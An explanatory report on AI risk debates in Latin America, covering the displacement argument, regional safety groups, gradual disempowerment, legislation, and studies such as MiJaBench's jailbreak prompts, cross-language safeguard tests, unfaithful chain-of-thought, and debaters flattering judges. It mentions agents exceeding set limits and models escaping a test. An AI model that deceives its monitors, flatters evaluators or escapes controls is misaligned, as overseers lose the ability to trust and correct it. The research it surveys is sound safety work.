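The weak point is the word "hypothetical". It accurately describes a superintelligence that turns on its makers, but it is less accurate for agents that exceed the limits people set for them, since companies had disclosed such incidents before Aragon wrote. Dangers also shouldn't be ignored just because they are hypothetical. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics of the existential risk debate, defends the basic risk management rule that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In Brazil, the collapse of the Brumadinho mining dam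 was hypothetical until January 2019, when it killed about 270 people, a few months after an outside auditor had certified the dam as stable.

### Two claims inside the displacement argument

Aragon's word "hides" expresses one version of the displacement argument, the claim that talk of catastrophic AI risk draws attention, money and legitimacy away from present harms. Revista Opera's *A IA nos matará?* (2026) argues more bluntly that AI companies use almost religious language to keep investors' expectations high and to divert attention from existing risks. The argument also appears outside Latin America. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today, a phrase that *Big bang, low bar* criticizes.

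The argument contains an empirical claim and a moral one. The empirical claim is that attention to catastrophic risk makes people or institutions pay less attention to present harms than they otherwise would. Evidence that catastrophe gets a lot of attention, or that discrimination gets too little, would not be enough to establish this, because discrimination might get too little anyway, as it did before ChatGPT existed. Whether companies intend to distract the public, as Revista Opera alleges, is a separate question, because they could try and fail, or do so unintentionally.

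The moral claim is that a small group, mostly in rich countries, defines the danger for everyone, and that the people AI already harms should have a say. Evidence about whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms cannot settle this claim. A small group could define the danger without any shift in attention, and if a representative assembly chose to move money from present harms to existential risk, attention would shift even though the people affected had a say.

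Critics often say that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, which then crowd out present concerns. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this empirical claim into three steps: hype must have increased, the talk must have caused the increase, and the increase must have distracted people from present harms. The second step is doubtful because there is a simpler explanation for the increase. ChatGPT's success attracted investment, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about existential risk. The third step is also open to question, since companies have their own reasons to care about immediate harms that damage their brands.

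### Has attention moved?

The best direct test of whether talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms concerns individuals. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

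Overall, people who read the existential headlines did not rate immediate risks lower than the control group did, which suggests that catastrophe does not displace present harms in people's minds. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first study, they also slightly raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm. In every group of the largest study, participants considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones.

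In the second study, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study, with 4,800 Americans, did not reproduce it, so a large effect is unlikely. But half of the second study's 3,000 participants were British, and nobody repeated the test in Britain.

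Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than years of news and lobbying, and survey respondents have no budget to divide. If a newspaper sends its only technology reporter to an AI safety summit, it has one fewer story about police cameras, even if its readers remain concerned about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effect on agendas, funding and regulators an open question.

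Studies of published research come closer to measuring institutions. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI safety grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none name Black or African-diaspora communities. Harms that directly affect society are mentioned in 11% of safety papers, compared with 78% of ethics papers. More than half of the 254 papers focused on race appeared at three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers.

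The study is good evidence that the two subjects are discussed separately, but part of the gap follows from its definitions. The study put each paper in a single class, and its definition of ethics included discrimination while its definition of safety did not, so a paper mainly about racial bias would almost always count as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that definitions are a design choice, and they based theirs on how leading institutions use the terms. A safety paper could also discuss race in its body without mentioning it in the abstract.

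A rising share for safety also doesn't show that ethics lost anything. The number of papers per year at these conferences nearly tripled over the period, from 6,946 to 20,160, so ethics could have grown too, only more slowly than safety. To show displacement, a study would need to find researchers, conference places or grants that went to safety but would otherwise have gone to ethics.

Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines a network of 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, in which more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. If few people work in both fields, safety has probably not grown mainly by recruiting from ethics teams. The two could still compete for the same money. A study could test this by tracking whether funders that started paying for safety then cut their grants for work on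 discrimination, but none of these works does so.

None of these studies tested the claim in Latin America. The experiments used American and British participants, and the two studies of papers covered international conferences, so the results may not hold for the region. In the surveys that Gomez Pineda cites, discrimination was not a significant concern in any of the Latin American countries, so Brazilian or Mexican participants might weigh the risks differently from the start. The experiments would be cheap to repeat in Spanish and Portuguese.

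The region's legislation is a rougher test of the empirical claim that worries about superintelligence displace protection against present harms, and so far it does not support that claim. If the claim were true, lawmakers should have dropped such protection to make room for rules on frontier models. Senator Gomes in Brazil and President Kast's government in Chile did weaken it, but in response to economic arguments, not to make room for such rules.

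A defender of the displacement argument could answer that the economic arguments draw on the same excitement. If companies describe AI as powerful enough to end the world, a minister may conclude that the country must not miss out on it. This indirect version of Revista Opera's claim about investors is plausible, but ministers have simpler reasons to want investment.

### A shared cause

The moral objection holds up better. Silva and Oduro observe that companies develop frontier safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation or consultation with affected communities. They quote Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". The logic is hard to fault, but it would let almost any existential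 risk, however uncertain, outrank a wrongful arrest that has already happened, so a woman whom the police in Rio arrested by mistake would understandably not want him to set the priorities.

Giving her a say would change who decides, but nobody would have to stop considering the risk of losing control of AI. People in poor neighbourhoods depend on the same power grid, hospitals and banks as everyone else, and usually have fewer savings and alternatives when these fail. If an AI agent damaged a regional payment system, informal workers who live on each day's earnings would be among the first in trouble, so they have as much reason as anyone in California to ask whether a developer can stop its own models.

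*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage today's AI does to society and politics can also magnify other existential risks. If Brazilians had learned from years of fake videos to distrust official announcements, they would have good reason to think that a warning to disconnect a dangerous system was another fake.

Both concerns may arise because developers release powerful systems without answering to the people they affect. Aragon blames corporations for taking control of knowledge, Silva and Oduro criticise them for deciding alone what safety means, and Coxon accused two companies of recklessness. Some remedies would serve all of these critics. A regulator that can demand a company's test results could check them for racial bias as well as deception. A duty to report incidents would cover both a false match by a police camera and an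 agent that broke into a bank, and a power to suspend a system would be useful after either.

Agreement between critics focused on current harms and people worried about existential risk ends when money is short. A Brazilian regulator that can afford ten engineers must decide whether they audit police cameras or examine frontier models, which requires different skills. A critic who accepts that loss of control is possible may still want most of those engineers to work on cameras, because wrongful arrests are certain and Brazil has the power to stop them. Sovereignty can also conflict with caution if a government trying to catch up with foreign companies releases its own models before testing them properly.

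## Who in the region works on loss of control, and what have they found?

Several hundred people in Latin America belong to groups concerned with losing control of advanced AI, but far fewer do research on it. Most of the groups are less than five years old, and the largest is in Buenos Aires. No university in the region seems to have a permanent laboratory for technical AI safety, so researchers work through student groups, weekend competitions and departments with other priorities. Their most substantial finding comes from Brazil, where a university team showed that AI models refuse to attack some minorities far more reliably than others. People in the field often say that safeguards are also weaker in the region's languages, but the evidence is limited.

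### A hub in Buenos Aires

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) began in 2024. According to its 2026 funding appeal, *Help the Argentinian AI safety community grow*, it has more than 250 people in its WhatsApp group and a team of 16 volunteers. Its monthly events attract 50 to 80 people, about half of them newcomers. These numbers measure interest better than research capacity, and BAISH says its main limitation is a shortage of senior, full-time people.

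BAISH offers a scholarship called AISAR to help interested people start doing research. Scholars receive $600 a month and a computing budget for six months of research at 20 hours a week. Topics include evaluating and overseeing models, and interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. Six people took part in the second half of 2025, and the next round has places for 15.

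BAISH lists seven works by people connected to the hub between June and November 2025. Three came from hackathons, competitions in which teams produce research in a few days. One team, which included the hub's co-founder Luca De Leo, found four loopholes in a proposed moratorium on superintelligence, proposed ten amendments to close them, and won first place. Another team built tools to make tests of models' knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons harder to game.

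Two sister projects extend this work. FAIR does safety research at the University of Buenos Aires, and the Latin American Network for AI Safety (LANAIS) keeps a directory of experts across the region. LANAIS's online launch had 64 participants, according to BAISH's *LANAIS Launch Event*. BAISH also wants to found a think tank to advise Argentine politicians, but it has not yet found funding for the post. If it succeeds, deputies such as Brügge could ask the think tank about tests for deception.

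### Smaller groups, and two programmes that closed

AI Safety Brazil covers risks from biased algorithms to catastrophe, though many Latin American scholars treat these as rival concerns. CEGIA, also in Brazil, tries to bring safety into the country's debates on AI governance. AI Safety Mexico adapts foreign courses to Mexican conditions and runs VIGÍA, a project that tracks the country's AI rules, according to the directory *Comunidades & Organizaciones*.

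The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks) works from Spain but studies Latin America and publishes in Spanish. Besides AI, it has examined how Argentina could feed people if a nuclear war or volcanic eruption blocked out much of the sunlight.

Two of the region's best-known programmes had closed by mid-2026. Condor Camp, founded by Brazilians, introduced students to catastrophic risks, and the AI Futures Fellowship brought participants to ITAM, a private university in Mexico City. Foreign donors pay for most of this work, so a programme can close quickly when a grant ends. The oldest efforts date only from 2022, and few people have been in the field long enough to supervise newcomers.

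### Philosophers and computer scientists on alignment

The Brazilian philosopher Nicholas Kluge Corrêa has probably written more about alignment than any other philosopher from the region. He studied at PUCRS, a Catholic university in Porto Alegre, and has since worked at the University of Bonn. His doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Normativity* (2024), treats alignment as both a philosophical and an engineering problem. Developers want to teach human values to systems that are unlike people and learn in ways that are hard to inspect. Corrêa argues that they need to meet two sets of conditions. The first concerns the nature of minds and morality, and determines whether alignment is permissible. The second is a blueprint for aligning systems that learn from data. He then trained language models to show how the blueprint could work.

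In an earlier article, Corrêa and Nythamar de Oliveira, a philosopher at PUCRS, drew on the COVID-19 pandemic to argue that humanity's biggest problem in managing existential risks is its inability to coordinate. On this view, a technical solution to alignment would not be enough, because some governments and companies might not adopt it. COVID-19 vaccines existed by the end of 2020, but much of Latin America waited months for them.

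Corrêa, like most of the region's safety researchers, publishes much of his work in English, but Joaquín Machulsky wrote his October 2025 master's thesis, *Explorando AI Safety via Debate*, in Spanish. It builds on an experiment in which two programs name different digits for the same image. Each reveals a few pixels to a judge, which sees only those pixels and has to decide which program named the correct digit. Machulsky studied what happens when the judge is weak and one debater is more capable than the other, a situation that resembles a regulator facing a frontier developer.

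### Why work on this from Latin America?

People in the field give three main reasons for working on loss of control in Latin America. The region is exposed to advanced AI without influence over it, since companies in Brazil or Peru build on models they had no part in testing. The region also has diplomatic weight. Brazil has often mediated between larger powers, for instance in climate negotiations, and could do so again over AI. Finally, local researchers speak the languages in which foreign developers' safeguards may be weakest.

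Being exposed to AI risks gives people a reason to seek influence over AI, but not the influence itself. Experts surveyed by Ebner and colleagues listed a lack of political priority, legal authority and technical knowledge among the main barriers to preparing for these risks. They trusted researchers and civil society most, but saw them as lacking the power to shape decisions. They trusted companies least, although companies hold the technical knowledge. Regional researchers who can test models independently would therefore have expertise that governments need. Diplomacy depends on the same expertise, because a Brazilian mediator who proposed limits on frontier models would have to know whether anyone could verify compliance.

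### How people could lose influence step by step

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of AI slowly, without a rogue AI seizing power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. Workers, consumers, soldiers and officials make these systems run, so those in charge have to keep them fairly content. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy.

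About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does most of the work, wages stop being the main way that money reaches households, and companies have less reason to produce what households want. This can happen even if no executive wants it, because a company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose customers to a faster competitor that does not.

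Culture would change in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which limited how harmful they could be, because an idea that destroyed its community would lose the people who spread it. If AI systems write and recommend most content, and increasingly consume it too, an idea could spread without benefiting anyone.

States depend on people for taxes and to serve as police officers and soldiers, who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies to a rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income. Such a government can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. An automated police force would also make protest less effective.

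These changes could reinforce one another. AI companies could use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. Remedies might also backfire. For example, if the government supported everyone who had lost a job to AI, it would gain power over them. People might eventually be unable to control resources or influence decisions, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves. This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions, so aligning each system with its owner would not solve the problem.

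How worrying gradual disempowerment is depends on whether people can keep power once nobody needs their work. Oil states are mixed evidence. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, and Venezuela was a democracy for four decades while living largely on it. But neither replaced its officials and soldiers with machines, so neither tests the whole argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises another part of the argument, the assumption in several accounts that AI will progress without interruption. If progress stalled or societies slowed adoption, people would have more time to respond.

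### Is this dependency under another name?

A Brazilian argument from 2026 is that gradual disempowerment is a long-range version of something Latin Americans have feared for decades. Dependency theorists such as Fernando Henrique Cardoso, later president of Brazil, and the Chilean sociologist Enzo Faletto argued in the 1960s that foreign capital and demand shaped the region's economies, with the cooperation of local elites. In their view, a country could have elections, factories and its own currency while foreigners made many of its most important decisions.

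In both accounts, people lose influence through many separate choices that seem sensible at the time, while formal institutions survive. The courts of Buenos Aires, for example, will find their move to ChatGPT hard to reverse if they lose the staff who could build another local program like PROMETEA. In both accounts, the people losing influence may also go along with it because some of them profit in the short run.

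Dependency theory describes relations among people. When a foreign company controls a Chilean mine, its managers and shareholders are in charge, and Chileans can demand a larger share. In gradual disempowerment, though, the shareholders may eventually lose control as well. Foreign owners also needed the region's workers and minerals, which gave it some bargaining power. Mexico could nationalise its oil in 1938 because the oil was in Mexico. A country that rents a foreign model has nothing comparable to take over, and strikes lose their force if AI replaces workers.

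The remedies differ for the same reason. Dependency theory suggests that a country should build its own technology. The Chilean centre CENIA has tried to do this with LatamGPT, an open model trained on regional texts. If a ministry replaced its officials with such a model, Latin Americans would own the technology, but the ministry would no longer have officials who could refuse an unlawful order.

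Dependency theory offers an account of who loses first, which gradual disempowerment lacks. Kulveit and colleagues mostly write about humanity as a whole. They describe a state funded by taxing AI profits, but that requires AI companies to tax, and Latin American countries have few. If foreign AI replaced Colombian workers, Colombia would lose taxes on their wages and spending, while another country taxed most of the profits. They come closest to saying who loses first when they compare people in an AI-run culture to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art flourishes while their cultures remain marginal. But settlers and governments took power from those peoples, so the example fits a history of colonisation at least as well as one of gradual drift.

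Brazilians also have a name for adapting a foreign idea in this way, *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism. The poet Oswald de Andrade used it in a 1928 manifesto to argue that Brazilian artists should devour European culture and make something of their own from it. Applied to AI safety, it offers an alternative both to joining foreign institutions and to building a separate Brazilian AI. A Brazilian safety test that borrows a foreign method and changes whom it protects is a better example than the region's AI bills, which mostly copy Europe's risk tiers.

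### MiJaBench and the groups that models fail to protect

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for hate speech, and testers often report a single refusal rate for all such requests. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) at the Federal University of Goiás in central Brazil tested whether that rate hides differences depending on whom the hate speech targets. Their test, MiJaBench, consists of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

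To build it, they took hateful statements from two collections, one in English and one in Portuguese. They didn't translate the statements because an insult in one culture may mean nothing in another. They then placed each statement in an invented scene and applied one of four tricks: giving the model a role to play, disguising the request in code or another format, leading the model to the answer in steps, or presenting the hatred as an exercise in logic. A large language model wrote the final prompts.

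The result was 43,961 prompts, 25,981 in English and 17,980 in Portuguese. They target 16 groups, including Black people, Jews, Muslims, Native peoples, women, LGBTQIA+ people and people with disabilities. Latinos and Mexicans appear only in the English prompts, and immigrants and the elderly only in the Portuguese ones.

Brito and colleagues tried every prompt on 14 models. Twelve were open models of different sizes from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and the other two were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Three models judged the 615,454 responses by majority vote. Their verdicts matched those of human annotators on 90.5% of a sample of 2,112 responses.

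Within a single model, the refusal rate differed by up to 42% depending only on the group. The table shows how many percentage points each group's average rate was above or below the overall average, for groups that appear in both languages.

| Group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.29 | +4.91 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.50 | +3.10 |
| Muslims | +4.89 | +2.11 |
| Jews | +1.24 | +4.38 |
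| Women | −3.35 | +0.53 |
| Native peoples | −2.10 | −1.13 |
| People with disabilities | −8.05 | −4.07 |

The order is similar in both languages, but most gaps are smaller in Portuguese. In English, the models also protected Mexicans well and Chinese people poorly, though both are common targets of xenophobia. Brito and colleagues suspect that developers train models mainly on American debates, in which some groups are more visible than others. That would fit the pattern, but they did not examine the training data.

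Larger models refused more often and less evenly across groups. The smallest Qwen model refused 2% of the English prompts and the largest 16%. The largest refused 31% of attacks on Black people, but only 7% of those on people with mental disabilities and 8% on people with physical disabilities. However, a Llama model with one billion parameters refused 36% overall, more than GPT-4o mini at 28%. Refusal rates also differed greatly between tricks, at about 39% for disguised requests and 7% for requests that presented hatred as logic.

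The most encouraging result came from retraining the small Llama model on examples of good and bad responses. When Brito and colleagues left out every example about Native Americans, the model's refusal rate for attacks against them still rose from 32% to 73%. When they instead left out examples of the logic trick, the refusal rate for that trick rose from 6% to 39%. The model had apparently learned something more general than a list of protected groups.

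MiJaBench has several limits. Its prompts are synthetic, and real users may write differently. It includes no harmless prompts, so the retrained model might also have begun to refuse reasonable questions about Native Americans. The English and Portuguese statements come from collections that were labelled differently, which weakens comparisons between the languages. One of the three judges, a Llama model, was also among the 14 models tested, all of which date from 2024 or 2025.

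Hate speech is a form of misuse, so the study is only indirectly relevant to loss of control. It tests whether safety training teaches a general principle or a set of triggers, and a model that had learned only triggers could behave well in every situation its developers tested but badly in a new one.

### Are safeguards weaker in Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous languages?

MiJaBench mainly compares groups, so the belief that safeguards weaken outside English is based on other research. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into several languages that are rare online, including Guaraní, which millions of people speak in Paraguay and neighbouring countries. GPT-4 complied with about 16% of the requests in Guaraní and about 1% in English.

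Later tests found smaller or less consistent differences. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI safety institutes and similar bodies tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Both models were already old. No Latin American government took part, and the tests didn't include Spanish, Portuguese or any Indigenous American language. Each institute contributed languages that its own staff knew, so a Brazilian or Mexican institute could have added some of the missing ones.

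*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested 61 configurations of models from five developers. Contrary to the usual expectation, jailbreaks worked most often in English in 22 of them, including every configuration of xAI's Grok and DeepSeek's models. OpenAI's GPT models were often weakest in Swahili or Javanese. The language in which guardrails are weakest therefore depends on who trained the model. Prompts about physical crimes such as theft tended to produce the largest differences between languages. A few differences came from bad translation, such as a request to hot-wire a car that became a request to warm it. The main set of prompts did not include Spanish or Portuguese, and the closest language in it was Italian.

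The best evidence on 2026 models concerns Spain. For *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote jailbreak prompts for ten countries, drawing on local institutions and crimes, and had native speakers check them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses to 50.2% of the prompts for Spain and 40.4% of those for the United States. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 45.8% and 30.4%, respectively.

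This suggests that the problem persisted in the spring of 2026, but it does not isolate the effect of language. The prompts differed between countries, so the Spanish ones may have been harder to resist. GPT-5.4 also did better on the German and Turkish prompts than on the American ones, which would not happen if it were weaker in every language other than English. None of the ten countries is in Latin America, and safeguards that catch an extortion scheme from Spain might miss its Mexican equivalent, or the reverse.

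Nobody seems to have repeated the Guaraní test on a recent model. The closest recent comparison comes from Nigeria. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell by 46 percentage points when testers switched from English to Yoruba. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the requests and resisted most attacks in all three languages tested, so developers can avoid the problem. The study also warns that a model may seem safe in Yoruba only because it doesn't understand the question. The same could happen in Quechua or Nahuatl, which have far fewer speakers than Yoruba. If so, models would become more dangerous in these languages for a while as their comprehension improved, unless their safeguards improved as quickly.

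The claim is therefore plausible for Spanish, unsettled for Portuguese, and supported for Indigenous languages mainly by one old test. These studies all measure whether models help users do harm. They don't test whether a model is more likely to deceive its evaluators in Spanish than in English, or whether software that monitors an agent for bad behaviour works as well when the agent reasons in Portuguese.

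### Reading a model's reasoning and judging its arguments

Researchers in Buenos Aires have worked more directly on supervising advanced models. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers hope to catch dangerous plans by reading it. This works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Iván Arcuschin, a computer scientist at the University of Buenos Aires, and co-authors abroad tested this in 2025 by asking models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and wrote a plausible justification each time. GPT-4o mini did something of this kind in 13% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it reasoned at length, did so in 0.04%.

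Arcuschin then worked with BAISH's co-founder Eitan Sprejer and three others on *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (2025). Earlier tests typically put a hint in a question and checked whether a model that changed its answer admitted using the hint. The paper adds a check for whether the reasoning mentions every factor needed to solve the problem. Some models appeared honest by the older test but left out so much that a supervisor would struggle to follow their reasoning. With the deceptive model in the earlier examples, a regulator could therefore read an accurate account of its reasoning and still miss the important part.

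Another approach is to have two AI systems debate a question before a less knowledgeable judge. Its supporters assume that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, so honesty should win. Carro, Mester and colleagues, most of whom work at Argentine universities, tested part of this assumption in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025). Previous experiments had used questions with known answers, but a model told to defend a false answer might have given that answer itself, and so would not be lying. Carro and colleagues therefore chose moral dilemmas and disputed opinions, and first measured which side each model favoured.

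The researchers asked each of 300 questions several times and in different words, and kept only the 145 that every model answered consistently. Four models then debated one another, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. Before some debates, the researchers described the judge to a model as someone who disagreed with it, and let the model choose which side to argue.

The debating models often abandoned their own view to suit the judge. They were more persuasive when they defended the view they had originally favoured, which supports the case for debate. But when another model, GPT-5, compared individual arguments, it rated the arguments against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant. When the debaters took turns, the judge tended to favour whoever spoke second, an advantage that disappears if both submit their arguments at the same time.

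The judge's own opinions may explain part of the result. It chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. If the judge shared the debaters' original views, which is likely for models trained on similar text, the debaters would win more often when defending those views even if honesty gave them no advantage. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's beliefs mattered, that their measure of beliefs is weak, and that they used no human judges. They also could not check whether debate led to correct answers, because the questions had none. Their study is better evidence that models flatter judges than that debate reveals the truth.

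### Would the same people achieve more abroad?

Some Latin Americans in the field doubt that the region is the right place for this work. One objection from Chile is that people often prefer local projects without good evidence that these do the most good, and that most of the strongest opportunities are in the United States, China, Britain and the European Union. The companies that train frontier models, the largest safety institutes and most senior researchers are in a few of those places.

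BAISH's record partly supports this. It has helped place at least five members in full-time safety jobs, at organisations such as Apart Research and Equistamp, and 20 in outside fellowships and training programmes. It says it aims to prepare people for work "locally or abroad". People can work remotely for a foreign organisation without leaving Buenos Aires, but they are still unlikely to train Argentine officials or supervise students at the university.

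*Running the Bogota hub*, an organiser's account of a 2026 hackathon in Colombia, reports that newcomers produced internationally recognised research in a weekend. The event attracted 179 applicants and cost $104 per participant. According to the account, the region has enough talented people, and the limit was the organisers' time rather than money. One of the contacts from the event may now lead to a Colombian research group on controlling AI systems.

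The reply that talented people live in Bogotá does not answer the objection, because a researcher who wants to examine a frontier model from the inside will still learn more at the company that built it. The Bogotá organiser also wants a local programme that reliably moves people into safety careers, wherever those are.

The case for staying in the region is strongest for work that needs local knowledge. A team in London would struggle to write convincing jailbreaks about Mexican extortion, or to judge whether a model's answer in Guaraní is dangerous or just confused. Someone in California cannot staff a Brazilian safety institute or answer a deputy's questions in Lima. Interpretability research doesn't depend on location in the same way, and someone who learns it abroad may do more for the region by returning later, if a job is available.

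## How much attention does loss of control get, when it is measured?

Loss of control gets very little attention on every available measure, although most of these measures could easily miss it. In 2025 Brazil's Chamber of Deputies held 11 hearings with outside speakers on the country's AI bill, and a detailed study of those hearings never mentions loss of control. None of eight AI laws, bills and drafts from six countries is known to base duties on how capable a model is. Newspapers in the region reported the warning of a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, but they ran it as technology, business or foreign news. When pollsters gave Brazilians a list of fears about AI, the list did not include losing control of it.

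### Eleven hearings in Brasília

The Chamber's special committee on Bill 2338/2023 held 12 hearings, the first to settle its work plan and the other 11 to hear outside speakers. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) studied those 11 for Data Privacy Brasil in *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*. They summarised the speeches, checked the later ones against the Chamber's minutes, and grouped speakers into four sectors by the organisation they represented. They also compared the speeches with the Senate's final report to find arguments new to Congress. Data Privacy Brasil took part in the debate it studied, as one of its directors, Bruno Bioni, spoke at the first of the 11 hearings.

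The private sector had the largest share of speakers (33.1%), followed by government (27.7%), civil society (21.6%), and the technical and scientific community (15%). These figures are averages of each hearing's percentages, and they add up to only 97.4%. The 15% seems to be a mistake, since the study's figures for the individual hearings average 17.6%.

"Civil society" covers more than activists. Six of the sector's 14 appearances were at two hearings on copyright, where speakers represented record companies, publishers and musicians, among others. Rodrigues and colleagues also count Conexis Brasil, which represents telecoms companies, as civil society in one table and as private in another, and they acknowledge that the line between the two sectors is blurred. No civil society group spoke at the three hearings on competitiveness and infrastructure.

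OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta each sent a speaker. No listed speaker represented AI Safety Brazil, CEGIA or any other organisation that works mainly on catastrophic risk.

Rodrigues and colleagues identify six dominant topics: the balance between innovation and regulation, data centres and other infrastructure, fundamental rights, copyright, digital sovereignty, and AI governance. They did not publish how often each topic came up, so the list depends on their judgement. It also depends on the committee's agenda. The committee held two hearings each on definitions of AI and models of regulation, on infrastructure, on copyright, and on AI in public services and critical infrastructure. It held one each on fundamental rights, governance and competitiveness. None was specifically about the safety of the most capable models.

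The Portuguese terms for loss of control, existential risk and superintelligence do not appear in the study at all, while *soberania* (sovereignty) appears more than a dozen times. Three passages come closest:

- Speakers on fundamental rights discussed tools for reducing bias and "systemic risks", a term the study does not define.
- One proposal compared general-purpose models to engines, and the products that use them to cars. It called for separate rules for each.
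- Another proposal would classify AI in public services as high-risk where it acts with a high degree of autonomy. Its purpose was to spare public bodies from too much regulation.

The study presents the engine comparison as a way to fit the rules to each stage of the supply chain. The comparison could also have led to a discussion of dangerous capabilities, because a fault in an engine affects every car that contains it, but the study does not report that anyone proposed tests for deception or hacking ability.

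The 42-page summary may have left out a passing mention of loss of control, which anyone could check by searching the recordings and transcripts the Chamber has published. But the subject probably did not take up much time. Rodrigues and colleagues were looking for arguments that were new to Congress, and an argument about AI escaping human control would have been new. The ideas they recorded as new or little explored include digital sovereignty for individual states, shared computing facilities and bioethics committees for AI in health care.

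The hearings also ended nine months before Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped a test, so they show what concerned speakers before the incidents of 2026. The regional seminars that followed in late 2025 were even less likely to cover such failures. At the first, the committee's president, Luísa Canziani, said they would explore success stories of AI in Brazil.

### What the laws and bills contain

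A content analysis, in which researchers code many documents by the same rules, would be a better measure than one set of hearings. The most relevant one is a 2023 review of 200 AI guidelines and policies from around the world by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa, Nythamar de Oliveira and colleagues, a largely Brazilian team. They found 17 recurring principles, with transparency, reliability and justice among the most common. They also coded whether each document dealt with short-term or long-term effects, and very few dealt with the long term. However, only a small part of their sample came from South America, and most of the region's AI bills are more recent than the review. It is unclear whether anyone has coded those bills, or the region's AI strategies, for catastrophic risk.

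The five markers can pick up the most relevant provisions, which a count of phrases such as *pérdida de control* or *riesgo existencial* would miss. Argentina's Brügge bill refers to "ultimate control" of AI, and Peru's regulation to "high complexity for human supervision". The table applies the markers to the main national texts, with the EU AI Act for comparison. "Not reported" means that secondhand descriptions of a text do not mention the marker, although the full text might include it.

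| Text | Status | Names the risk | Trigger | Tests | Incident reports | Evaluating body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 (text of November 2024) | Senate passed a later version | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Chile, motion of 2023 | Merged with the 2024 bill | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Chile, bill of 2024 | In the Senate, but the government wants to replace it | No | No | No | No | No |
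| Mexico, Senate draft of 2025 | Working document | Not reported | No | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Mexico, Ruiz bill of 2026 | In committee in July 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Partly at most | Not reported | Partly at most |
| Peru, regulation of 2025 | In force | No | No | Partly at most | No | No |
| Colombia, bill 043 of 2025 | May have lapsed | No | No | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
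| Argentina, Brügge bill of 2026 | Introduced in July 2026 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| EU AI Act | In force, with some duties postponed | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the 40 entries for the eight Latin American texts, three are a clear yes, nine are partial at most, 18 are a no, and ten are unknown. The three clear yeses are all for incident reports, and they come from three texts, none of which is in force.

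A duty to report incidents is weak evidence of concern about loss of control, because a legislator who had never heard of frontier models might well include one to help people refused loans by faulty software. A trigger based on computing power would be stronger evidence, because nobody would write one to stop a biased hiring tool. None of the seven texts where the answer is known has such a trigger, which is stronger evidence about the level of concern than the three reporting duties are.

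A text's omission of loss of control is better evidence of neglect if the drafters knew about the risk and had an obvious place to mention it. Neither condition was clearly met in 2023, but both were met for the Chilean and Brazilian bills of 2024, because by then the two governments had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the EU had shown where a law could put rules on general-purpose models.

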